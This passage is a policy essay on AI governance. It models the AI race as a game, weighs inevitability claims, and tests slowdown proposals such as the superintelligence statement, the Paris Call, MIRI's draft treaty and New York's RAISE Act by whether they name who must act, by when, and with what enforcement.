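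If the other side stays out, building is worth 9 − 20p on average and staying out is worth nothing, so building is better only if p is below 45%. If the other side builds, building too is worth −1 − 10p and staying out is worth −10, so building is better unless p is above 90%. A side that puts the risk below 45% should always build, and one that puts it above 90% never should. Between those values, the game is a stag hunt, and each side does best by copying the other.

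Grace says that her numbers are made up and that human extinction would be more than ten times as bad as the cost of building AI. If the disaster counts as a loss of 100 units, building alone is worthwhile only when the risk is below about 8%. The 90% threshold doesn't change, because the disaster hurts a side equally whether or not that side took part.

In a survey that Grace cites, the median machine-learning researcher put the chance that AI would destroy humanity at 5% to 10%. A developer who accepted the 10% figure would always build in the first version of the game, but in the second it would stay out if its rival did. So two developers who agree on the probability of disaster could still disagree about whether to race, because one cares more about what would be destroyed.

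Most specialists on mirror bacteria seem to agree that creating them would be bad for everyone, including the creator, but AI developers don't agree that this is true of advanced AI. Evidence that convinced them could do more for restraint than a treaty they all wanted to evade.

### Which inevitability claims survive

One clear counterexample refutes a claim about every technology, even if the example comes from a biased list. Sweden could probably have built a nuclear bomb and didn't, so people don't always build a valuable technology once they can. Nixon gave up biological weapons that worked, which refutes the claim that no government gives up a weapon while its rivals might keep theirs.

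These cases also show that temporary restraint counts. Biologists needed only seven months to agree on safety rules for recombinant DNA. Grace suspects that people who worry about AI tend to think in absolutes, and so treat any delay as worthless if nobody can stall AI forever.

The record of restraint does not weaken the claim that somebody will eventually build advanced AI. Most of the restraint on record has lasted less than sixty years, and much of it left people with the knowledge needed to start again. Past cases also don't refute a forecast that advanced AI will arrive by 2035. They provide no general rate of restraint to weigh against the forecast, and the forecaster may already have allowed for the chance that governments will intervene.

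Past cases also can't settle whether advanced AI will arrive whatever anyone does, because no earlier technology was both as profitable as AI and as easy to copy as a finished model. People who think it will arrive regardless need evidence about AI in particular, not a general claim that technology can't be stopped. Their best evidence is that training gets cheaper and models spread within months. This is good evidence that one company couldn't prevent advanced AI by stopping its own work, but much weaker evidence that the leading developers, their chip suppliers and the American and Chinese governments couldn't delay it together.

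## What changes when governance proposals name the actor

The leading developers, their chip suppliers, and the American and Chinese governments may be able to delay advanced AI if they act together. But "we must slow down AI" doesn't specify what any of them should do. A proposal has to answer six questions before anyone can carry it out.

1. Who must act?
2. What must they do?
3. Under what condition?
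4. By when?
5. Who checks?
6. What follows if they fail?

A duty-bearer is the person or body that must act. "Everyone should have a safe boiler" has no duty-bearer. In England, a landlord who lets a home with a gas boiler must have a registered engineer check it every year, and the Health and Safety Executive can prosecute landlords who don't. A reader can answer all six questions from that rule, and a tenant can find out whether her landlord has kept it by asking for the certificate.

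A proposal can answer all six questions and still be a bad idea, as a law ordering Nvidia to double its output by March would be. An appeal meant only to change people's minds may be worth making even if it answers none of them.

### Rewriting "we must slow down AI"

Here are four sentences that could replace "we must slow down AI", with invented dates and numbers.

- Anthropic's board should forbid any new pretraining run before July 2027.
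- From January 2027, Nvidia should stop selling its best chips to developers that refuse outside inspection.
- By the end of 2027, Congress should require a licence for every training run above 10^25 operations.
- By the end of 2027, the American and Chinese governments should cap training runs at 10^26 operations and admit each other's inspectors.

Anthropic's board could order a delay at once, without anyone else's consent. This would be expensive, because the company would still have to pay for the computing it has reserved and its customers could move to a rival. It would probably be legal, since the directors of a public benefit corporation may weigh the public's interests against the shareholders'. A delay that Anthropic agreed with OpenAI and Google would slow AI much more, but it would be legally riskier, because American antitrust law restricts agreements between competitors to hold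 back their products.

Nvidia could put pressure on many developers at once, though Google, which designs its own chips, would benefit if they struggled. Nvidia would lose sales, and its chief executive is among those who want to press ahead at full speed, according to The Brussels Times' *UN chief calls for independent oversight of AI risks* (2026). American companies can usually choose their customers, but Nvidia also develops frontier models, so a developer it turned away might accuse it of using its power over chips to hurt a competitor. Many people who want AI to slow down would also object to a chip company deciding who may train a model.

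Congress could pass a law binding every developer in the United States, including companies that don't exist yet, though Moonshot AI in Beijing could ignore it. The law would need the president's signature or a two-thirds vote in both chambers to override a veto. If the law required a licence, the cost would burden small developers most, because they have fewer lawyers. Some companies might move their training abroad, and others might argue in court that the law restricts speech, since American judges have treated some computer code as speech.

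An agreement between the two governments would cover nearly all the frontier developers and let each country's inspectors into the other's most valuable data centres. A treaty would need a two-thirds vote in the US Senate. The president could make a less formal agreement alone, but his successor could drop it.

Someone could reasonably support any one of these four sentences and oppose the other three. A person who agrees that "we must slow down AI" hasn't yet agreed to any of them.

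### Appeals, declarations and talks

The Future of Life Institute published its statement on superintelligence on 22 October 2025 (Bloomberg, *Prince Harry, Geoffrey Hinton Call for AI Superintelligence Ban*, 2025). It begins "We call for a prohibition", and its signers want superintelligence banned until the public strongly supports building it and most scientists agree that developers can build it safely and control it.

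The "we" in this statement clearly means the people who signed it. But they didn't specify who should impose the prohibition, by when, or what should happen to a company that broke it. They set conditions for lifting it without naming anyone to judge whether those conditions hold. The scientists could be all AI researchers or only those who don't work for developers, and the public could be Americans or everyone alive.

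The signers may not agree about what they asked for. Stuart Russell, a computer scientist who signed, said the statement was "not a ban or even a moratorium in the usual sense" but a proposal to require adequate safety measures. The press release *Prominent Scientists, Faith Leaders, Policymakers and Artists Call for a Prohibition* (Hardin, 2026) quotes both him and Anthony Aguirre, the institute's executive director. Aguirre complained that no developer had been "asking humanity if this is OK", and added, "We did". The institute had polled about 2,000 Americans.

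António Guterres named both an actor and a deadline. Xinhua's *Guterres calls for multilateral framework to manage AI risks worldwide* (2026) reported that, at a summit in Barbados on 23 November 2026, he urged the UN's member states to develop a framework for managing AI risks within a year, with independent oversight. The Express Tribune's *UN chief calls for AI risk management framework within a year* (2026) reported that he suggested they start with safety measures, a testing regime and basic requirements for oversight.

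In November 2027, anyone will be able to check whether the framework exists. But 193 states share the duty to write it, so each can wait for the others, and Guterres can't penalise any of them. The day after the summit, he told the Security Council that accountability must also reach the companies that build AI (Xinhua, *UN chief calls for cooperation to set up guardrails for AI*, 2026). That adds more parties with duties but leaves open whom they would answer to.

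He had been more definite in September about what wouldn't work. Xinhua's *UN chief calls for global effort to set up guardrails for AI* (2026) reports that he warned voluntary pauses won't solve the problem if they are isolated, unverifiable and unevenly applied. Much of that description fits the six-week delay that Anthropic began in November.

The Paris Call for AI Safety and Security, of 9 November 2026, is a joint promise by governments and companies. The Prime Minister of Canada's *Joint declaration on Paris call for AI safety and security* (2026) listed six governments and ten companies. A day later, Government.nl's *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026) listed nine governments and nine companies. Britain, Japan and Sierra Leone had joined, and the Japanese company Sakana AI was no longer listed.

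Some of the promises have "we" as their subject, which makes it unclear who will do what. "We commit to ensure strict compliance with rigorous safety standards" could mean that companies will obey the standards or that governments will enforce them. The standards are those that "competent national authorities" set or recognise. For Anthropic, OpenAI and Microsoft, which all signed, those authorities are mainly American, and the US government didn't sign. Neither did China, Google or Meta, according to *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call* (Stanciuc, 2026).

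Other promises name who is responsible, but how much they require depends on the verb. Developers "commit" to disclose what their models can do and to build ways of shutting them down, even during training and internal use. They also promise to support independent evaluation "where appropriate and proportionate to the risk", but nobody else is assigned to decide what is appropriate, so in practice each developer will. Developers only "acknowledge the risk" of people stripping the safeguards from a model. Governments commit to offer whistleblowers secure channels, which would be easy to check, but only "recognize the need" to clarify who is liable for large-scale damage. None of these promises has a deadline or a penalty. According to Stanciuc, the French safety group CeSIA complained that the declaration lacked teeth.

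When Donald Trump and Xi Jinping discussed AI in Shenzhen in November 2026, the right people were present, but it is hard to tell what they promised. Trump said they had agreed that some "joint guardrails" were needed, while according to the Chinese account the two countries would keep AI "always under human control", as Catherine Thorbecke (2026) reported in *The AI arms race has a new front*. The US Treasury Secretary, Scott Bessent, said the leaders had agreed that humans must always be involved in military decisions made with AI. Voice of America's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* (2026) notes that this agreement did not appear in any written statement after the talks. An officer therefore cannot look up whether a human must approve each target or only a list of targets.

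The two governments had been more concrete in September, when, according to Axios, the US announced a regular dialogue and a channel for reporting AI incidents. Each government can at least tell whether the other uses the channel.

### Two plans to limit computation

In *Close the Gates to an Inhuman Future*, Aguirre (2024) wrote that "we" should put a hard limit on the computation that goes into any neural network. A longer version from 2025, *Keep the Future Human*, replaced much of that "we" with specific actors. A standards body would define how to count computation. Developers would report their figures to a regulator for any model above 10^25 operations, at first every quarter. "Jurisdictions hosting AI systems" would cap each model at 10^27 operations in total and 10^20 operations a second. Judges could halt dangerous work, and executives could be personally liable for the harm it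 did.

Chips would help to enforce the caps. A chip can contain hardware that stops working unless it regularly receives permission, so whoever gives permission could switch off a model by withholding it. Aguirre calls this actor the "governor" and leaves to a footnote the important detail that by default it would be the company selling the chips. Under his plan, Nvidia might be able to switch off most of the world's frontier models unless a legislature gave that power to someone else.

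Most of 2026's Claude models also stayed below a tenth of his cap, so it would have stopped few of them, if any. He may have intended this, since he deliberately chose a figure higher than any model had reached. But if efficiency improves sixfold a year, as Ho and colleagues estimate, developers could do as much with 10^27 operations in 2027 as with 36 times as many in 2025. A legislature that wrote the figure into law would have to keep lowering it.

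The draft treaty from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) is stricter and more detailed. Scher and colleagues present it as an example of how the superintelligence statement's prohibition could work in practice. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) would require each member government to ban training runs above 10^24 operations. Runs between 10^22 and 10^24 would need written approval from on-site American and Chinese inspectors before starting. A government would have 24 hours to let inspectors into a suspected site and five days to answer another member's concerns. Punishments range from sanctions to confiscating hardware, and as a last resort members could sabotage or bomb it.

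The MIRI researchers regard their numbers as guesses but prefer them to adjectives, because numbers prevent arguments about what a word means. They cite a 1974 treaty that capped underground nuclear tests at 150 kilotons.

At $2 an hour for an H100 chip, a run at the upper limit of 10^24 operations costs about $1.4 million, and one at the lower limit of 10^22 costs about $14,000. Many university laboratories and start-ups that nobody would call frontier developers could afford such runs, so the two superpowers would have to send inspectors to them or grant them exemptions. Even 16 H100s, the most that anyone could run together without monitoring, would pass the lower limit in about 18 days, although they would need five years to reach the upper one.

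One weakness in the draft is who checks compliance. The United States and China would be the only initial members of its Executive Council, which acts by consensus, so either could block a surprise inspection of its own territory or a finding that it had cheated, much as the Soviet Union could veto complaints about biological weapons. The draft partly compensates by having both countries run their own verification and by letting members act alone in self-defence. But that leaves sanctions and force as the remedies against the two countries best able to resist them.

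Members could also attack AI facilities in countries that never joined. A government could therefore have duties under this treaty without agreeing to it.

### A law and a lawsuit

New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. Its main duties apply to frontier developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue, which must publish safety frameworks and report critical safety incidents within 72 hours. A first violation can bring a fine of up to $1 million, according to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026). The state's attorney general can sue violators.

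All six questions can be answered from the law, but it mainly regulates what developers disclose, not what they train. The fine is small for the companies it covers. At its third-quarter revenue, Anthropic would earn back a $1 million fine in about eight minutes, and bad publicity may worry it more.

Public Citizen and other nonprofits sued OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and SpaceX's AI division in San Francisco on 12 November 2026 to block further development of the most advanced models. Claims Journal's *OpenAI, Google, Anthropic Hit With Lawsuit Seeking Halt to Frontier AI Development* (2026) reports that the nonprofits rely on California's laws against unfair business practices and on company leaders' own warnings that AI could threaten humanity. Executives who wrote that "humanity" faces a grave danger may now have to explain to a judge what their companies were doing about it.

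The plaintiffs have a hard case. Since 2004, private parties who sue under California's main unfair-competition law have had to show that the practice cost them money or property, a requirement that doesn't suit an argument about extinction. A victory would also bind only the defendants, who don't include four of the eight frontier developers that the Center for American Progress names (Nvidia, Microsoft, DeepSeek and Moonshot AI).

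| Proposal | Who must act | By when | Who checks | What follows failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Superintelligence statement | Not specified | Not specified | Not specified | Not specified |
| Guterres's call | UN member states | November 2027 | An independent body, not yet chosen | Not specified |
| Paris Call | The signers, sometimes by role | Not specified | National authorities and outside evaluators | Not specified |
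| US-China talks | The two governments | Not specified | Not specified | Not specified |
| Aguirre's limits | Governments, developers and chip companies | In phases, without dates | Regulators, helped by controls in the chips | Liability and court orders |
| MIRI's draft treaty | Member states | Hours or days, once in force | American and Chinese inspectors and a technical body | Sanctions, then possibly force |
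| RAISE Act | Developers with over $500 million in revenue | 72 hours for incident reports | New York State | Fines |
| Public Citizen's lawsuit | Five named defendants | When the court orders it | The court | Penalties for contempt |

Tens of thousands of people have signed the superintelligence statement, the least detailed of the three proposals. MIRI's proposed treaty is detailed and ambitious, but no government has signed it. New York has passed a law that is detailed but modest.

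### What naming gains

When a governance proposal names Meta, a journalist can look up in January 2027 whether the company has published its safety framework. A proposal that "we" make AI safe doesn't identify whose actions she should check.

Naming who bears each duty also shows omissions that an author who writes "we" throughout could easily overlook. Only Aguirre's and MIRI's plans cover chip suppliers, and none of the eight proposals puts a direct duty on investors, who are the first to decide.

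Naming the actor also makes a proposal's drawbacks easier to see. Scher and colleagues estimate that if the United States paused alone, it might gain about six months before the nearest Chinese company caught up. "We should pause" obscures the fact that American companies would bear the losses for those six months. The MIRI researchers acknowledge that the drawbacks of their own plan include the loss of useful AI, losses for industry and financial markets, the end of the American lead and some risk that governments would abuse their new powers. They also admit that the political will for it doesn't yet exist.

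### Objections

Naming the actor can narrow a coalition. Steve Bannon, Donald Trump's former chief strategist, and Susan Rice, Barack Obama's former national security adviser, both signed the superintelligence statement. The AI Safety Newsletter called the signers the broadest group ever to sign an open letter about AI safety. Some of them would surely have refused to sign if the statement had demanded a new federal agency or a treaty with China.

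*Plan 1 and Plan 2*, an online post from the same month, defends this kind of vagueness. It admits that "Plan 1", stopping the race through international coordination, is underspecified, but suggests that many people could endorse it anyway, even if they doubt it would succeed. The post warns that asking people which side they are on could drive moderates towards those who want to race. But it also advises people not to take a general position if they think some versions of the plan would be worse than nothing. Many people probably do think so, given how differently a six-month pause and MIRI's treaty would work.

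Vague wording can also lose support. Britain refused to sign the Paris AI summit's declaration in February 2025, partly because the text lacked "practical clarity", according to ITPro's *UK and US reject Paris AI summit agreement*. In November 2026 it signed the Paris Call, which has somewhat clearer duties. Much else had changed by then, so the wording may have had little to do with Britain's decision.

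A movement can use a broad statement to show how many people are worried and let smaller groups draft the details, as MIRI did with its treaty. But signing the statement does not mean supporting that treaty.

A more troubling objection is that naming actors can lead people to blame individuals for a structural problem. In April 2026, someone threw a petrol bomb at Sam Altman's house, and some people on social media cheered. Police arrested a 20-year-old man who reportedly had a manifesto listing the names and home addresses of other AI executives, according to Transformer's *The AI safety movement needs normies*.

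A proposal can assign a duty to an office, such as OpenAI's board, without treating whoever holds it as an enemy. The duty then passes to the next holder of the office. But if Altman left, his successor would face the same investors, leases and rivals.

Proposals that name actors can also miss those who aren't yet in the field. Safe Superintelligence, a company that Ilya Sutskever co-founded in 2024, had raised billions of dollars by the following year without selling a product. A company like that could build a dangerous model and still fall below the RAISE Act's revenue threshold. Legislators can reduce this problem by defining who is covered by what they do, as MIRI's draft does by covering "any entity" in a member's territory that trains above the limit. But they then have to keep the limit up to date.

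Finally, a company that has to specify its own duties may promise only what it controls alone. Anthropic now separates its own commitments from what it recommends for the whole industry, and it could keep all its own commitments while the overall danger grew. In the Paris Call, developers promise to be able to shut down models "within their control". This is sensible, since Mistral, which signed, can't switch off copies of its open-weight models on other people's computers. It also means nobody has promised to deal with those copies. One remedy is to give companies the further duty of working for rules they can't impose alone.

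### Many hands and shared responsibility

In *Moral Responsibility of Public Officials* (1980), the political theorist Dennis Thompson described a related difficulty that he called the problem of many hands. When many officials contribute to a decision, it is hard even in principle to say who is responsible for the result.

He preferred to judge individuals by what they contributed and what they knew, and he didn't think officials could excuse themselves just by pointing out that someone else would have done the same. He rejected the easy solution of holding the person at the top responsible for everything, including what she couldn't have known. He also rejected the equally easy one of holding the whole organisation responsible, because that lets each person in it off lightly.

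Suppose a model causes a disaster. The engineers followed a schedule, the manager who set it relied on the safety team, the safety team reported that its tests were inconclusive, and the board never saw the report. Each can blame somebody else. In a 2014 article, Thompson suggested making particular people responsible in advance for how an organisation is designed and overseen. One executive would then have had a duty, before the disaster, to make sure the board saw inconclusive test results.

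Aguirre's plan would make companies jointly liable when several are responsible for a system. An injured person could recover the whole loss from any of them, and the companies would have to divide the bill among themselves. Victims would not have to work out which company caused the harm, but a company that contributed little might have to pay for others' mistakes.

The philosopher Iris Marion Young wrote about harms with no culprit. In *Responsibility for Justice* (2011), she imagines Sandy, a single mother who faces homelessness because she can't find a flat she can afford within reach of her job. Her landlord, the letting agents and her employer all behave decently and legally. Her trouble comes from the ordinary choices of thousands of people.

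Young thought that everyone who takes part in such a structure shares responsibility for changing it. This responsibility is forward-looking, meaning it requires people to organise and improve things but doesn't blame them for the past. It also varies, and Young wanted people to consider how much power they have over the structure, how much they benefit from it, how much they could gain from changing it, and whether they belong to a group that can already act together.

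The race between AI companies is partly like Sandy's housing market, since each company can obey the law and respond sensibly to its rivals while the result becomes more dangerous for everyone. On Young's account, chief executives and officials have duties because of their power, and investors have duties because they benefit. OpenAI's employees have duties partly because they have shown they can act together. Transformer similarly argues that customers, workers, investors and voters have the most leverage over large companies. So "we are all responsible for AI" can be true even though people have different duties, and Young's four considerations help to work out who should do what.

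Martha Nussbaum, who wrote the foreword to Young's book, objected that if people never deserve blame for neglecting a forward-looking responsibility, they can put it off forever. She argued that someone who should have acted last year and didn't is at fault this year. This seems right, and it explains why a deadline matters, since without one a company can always claim that it is still about to act.

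### Whether people keep specific duties better

The best evidence that naming matters comes from small acts by individuals. In a 1968 experiment by John Darley and Bibb Latané, people overheard what sounded like a stranger having a seizure. Of those who thought nobody else could hear, 85% went for help before it ended, compared with 31% of those who thought four others were listening. In a 1975 study by Thomas Moriarty, a researcher staged the theft of a radio on a beach. Of the people sitting nearby, 19 out of 20 intervened when the owner had asked them to watch his things, but only 4 out of 20 did when he hadn't.

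Adding detail to a duty has had a smaller effect. Katherine Milkman and colleagues found in 2011 that 33% of employees who received an ordinary reminder about free flu vaccinations got vaccinated, compared with 37% of those whose reminder prompted them to write down a date and time. An AI company's board might have to give up billions of dollars to carry out its duty, and these employees did not, so the results may not apply to the board.

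The evidence about AI companies is thin. At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, 16 of them promised to publish safety frameworks before the next summit, in February 2025. Several, including Meta, Amazon and Microsoft, published theirs in the final weeks before that summit, which suggests that the deadline mattered, though others missed it. *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang and colleagues, 2025) scored 16 companies on looser promises from 2023, and the average score was 52%. The two results aren't comparable, because Wang and colleagues measured only what companies disclosed, and a company may protect its models well without describing how.

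Griffin and colleagues showed that AI ethics guidelines usually only imply who has the duty to act, but they didn't test whether companies ignore such guidelines more than guidelines that name the actor. No study seems to have isolated the effect of naming an actor in AI policy.

Enforcement may matter more than wording. Anthropic disagreed with the US directive of June 2026 but obeyed it, as SecurityWeek reported, because the order had the force of law. The Soviet government, which faced no inspections, broke an equally clear duty under the Biological Weapons Convention.

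From January 2027, researchers can roughly compare how often developers meet the RAISE Act's 72-hour deadline with how often the same companies keep their undated promises in the Paris Call. If the companies comply with the Act more often, it will still be hard to tell whether the deadline or the threat of a fine was the reason.
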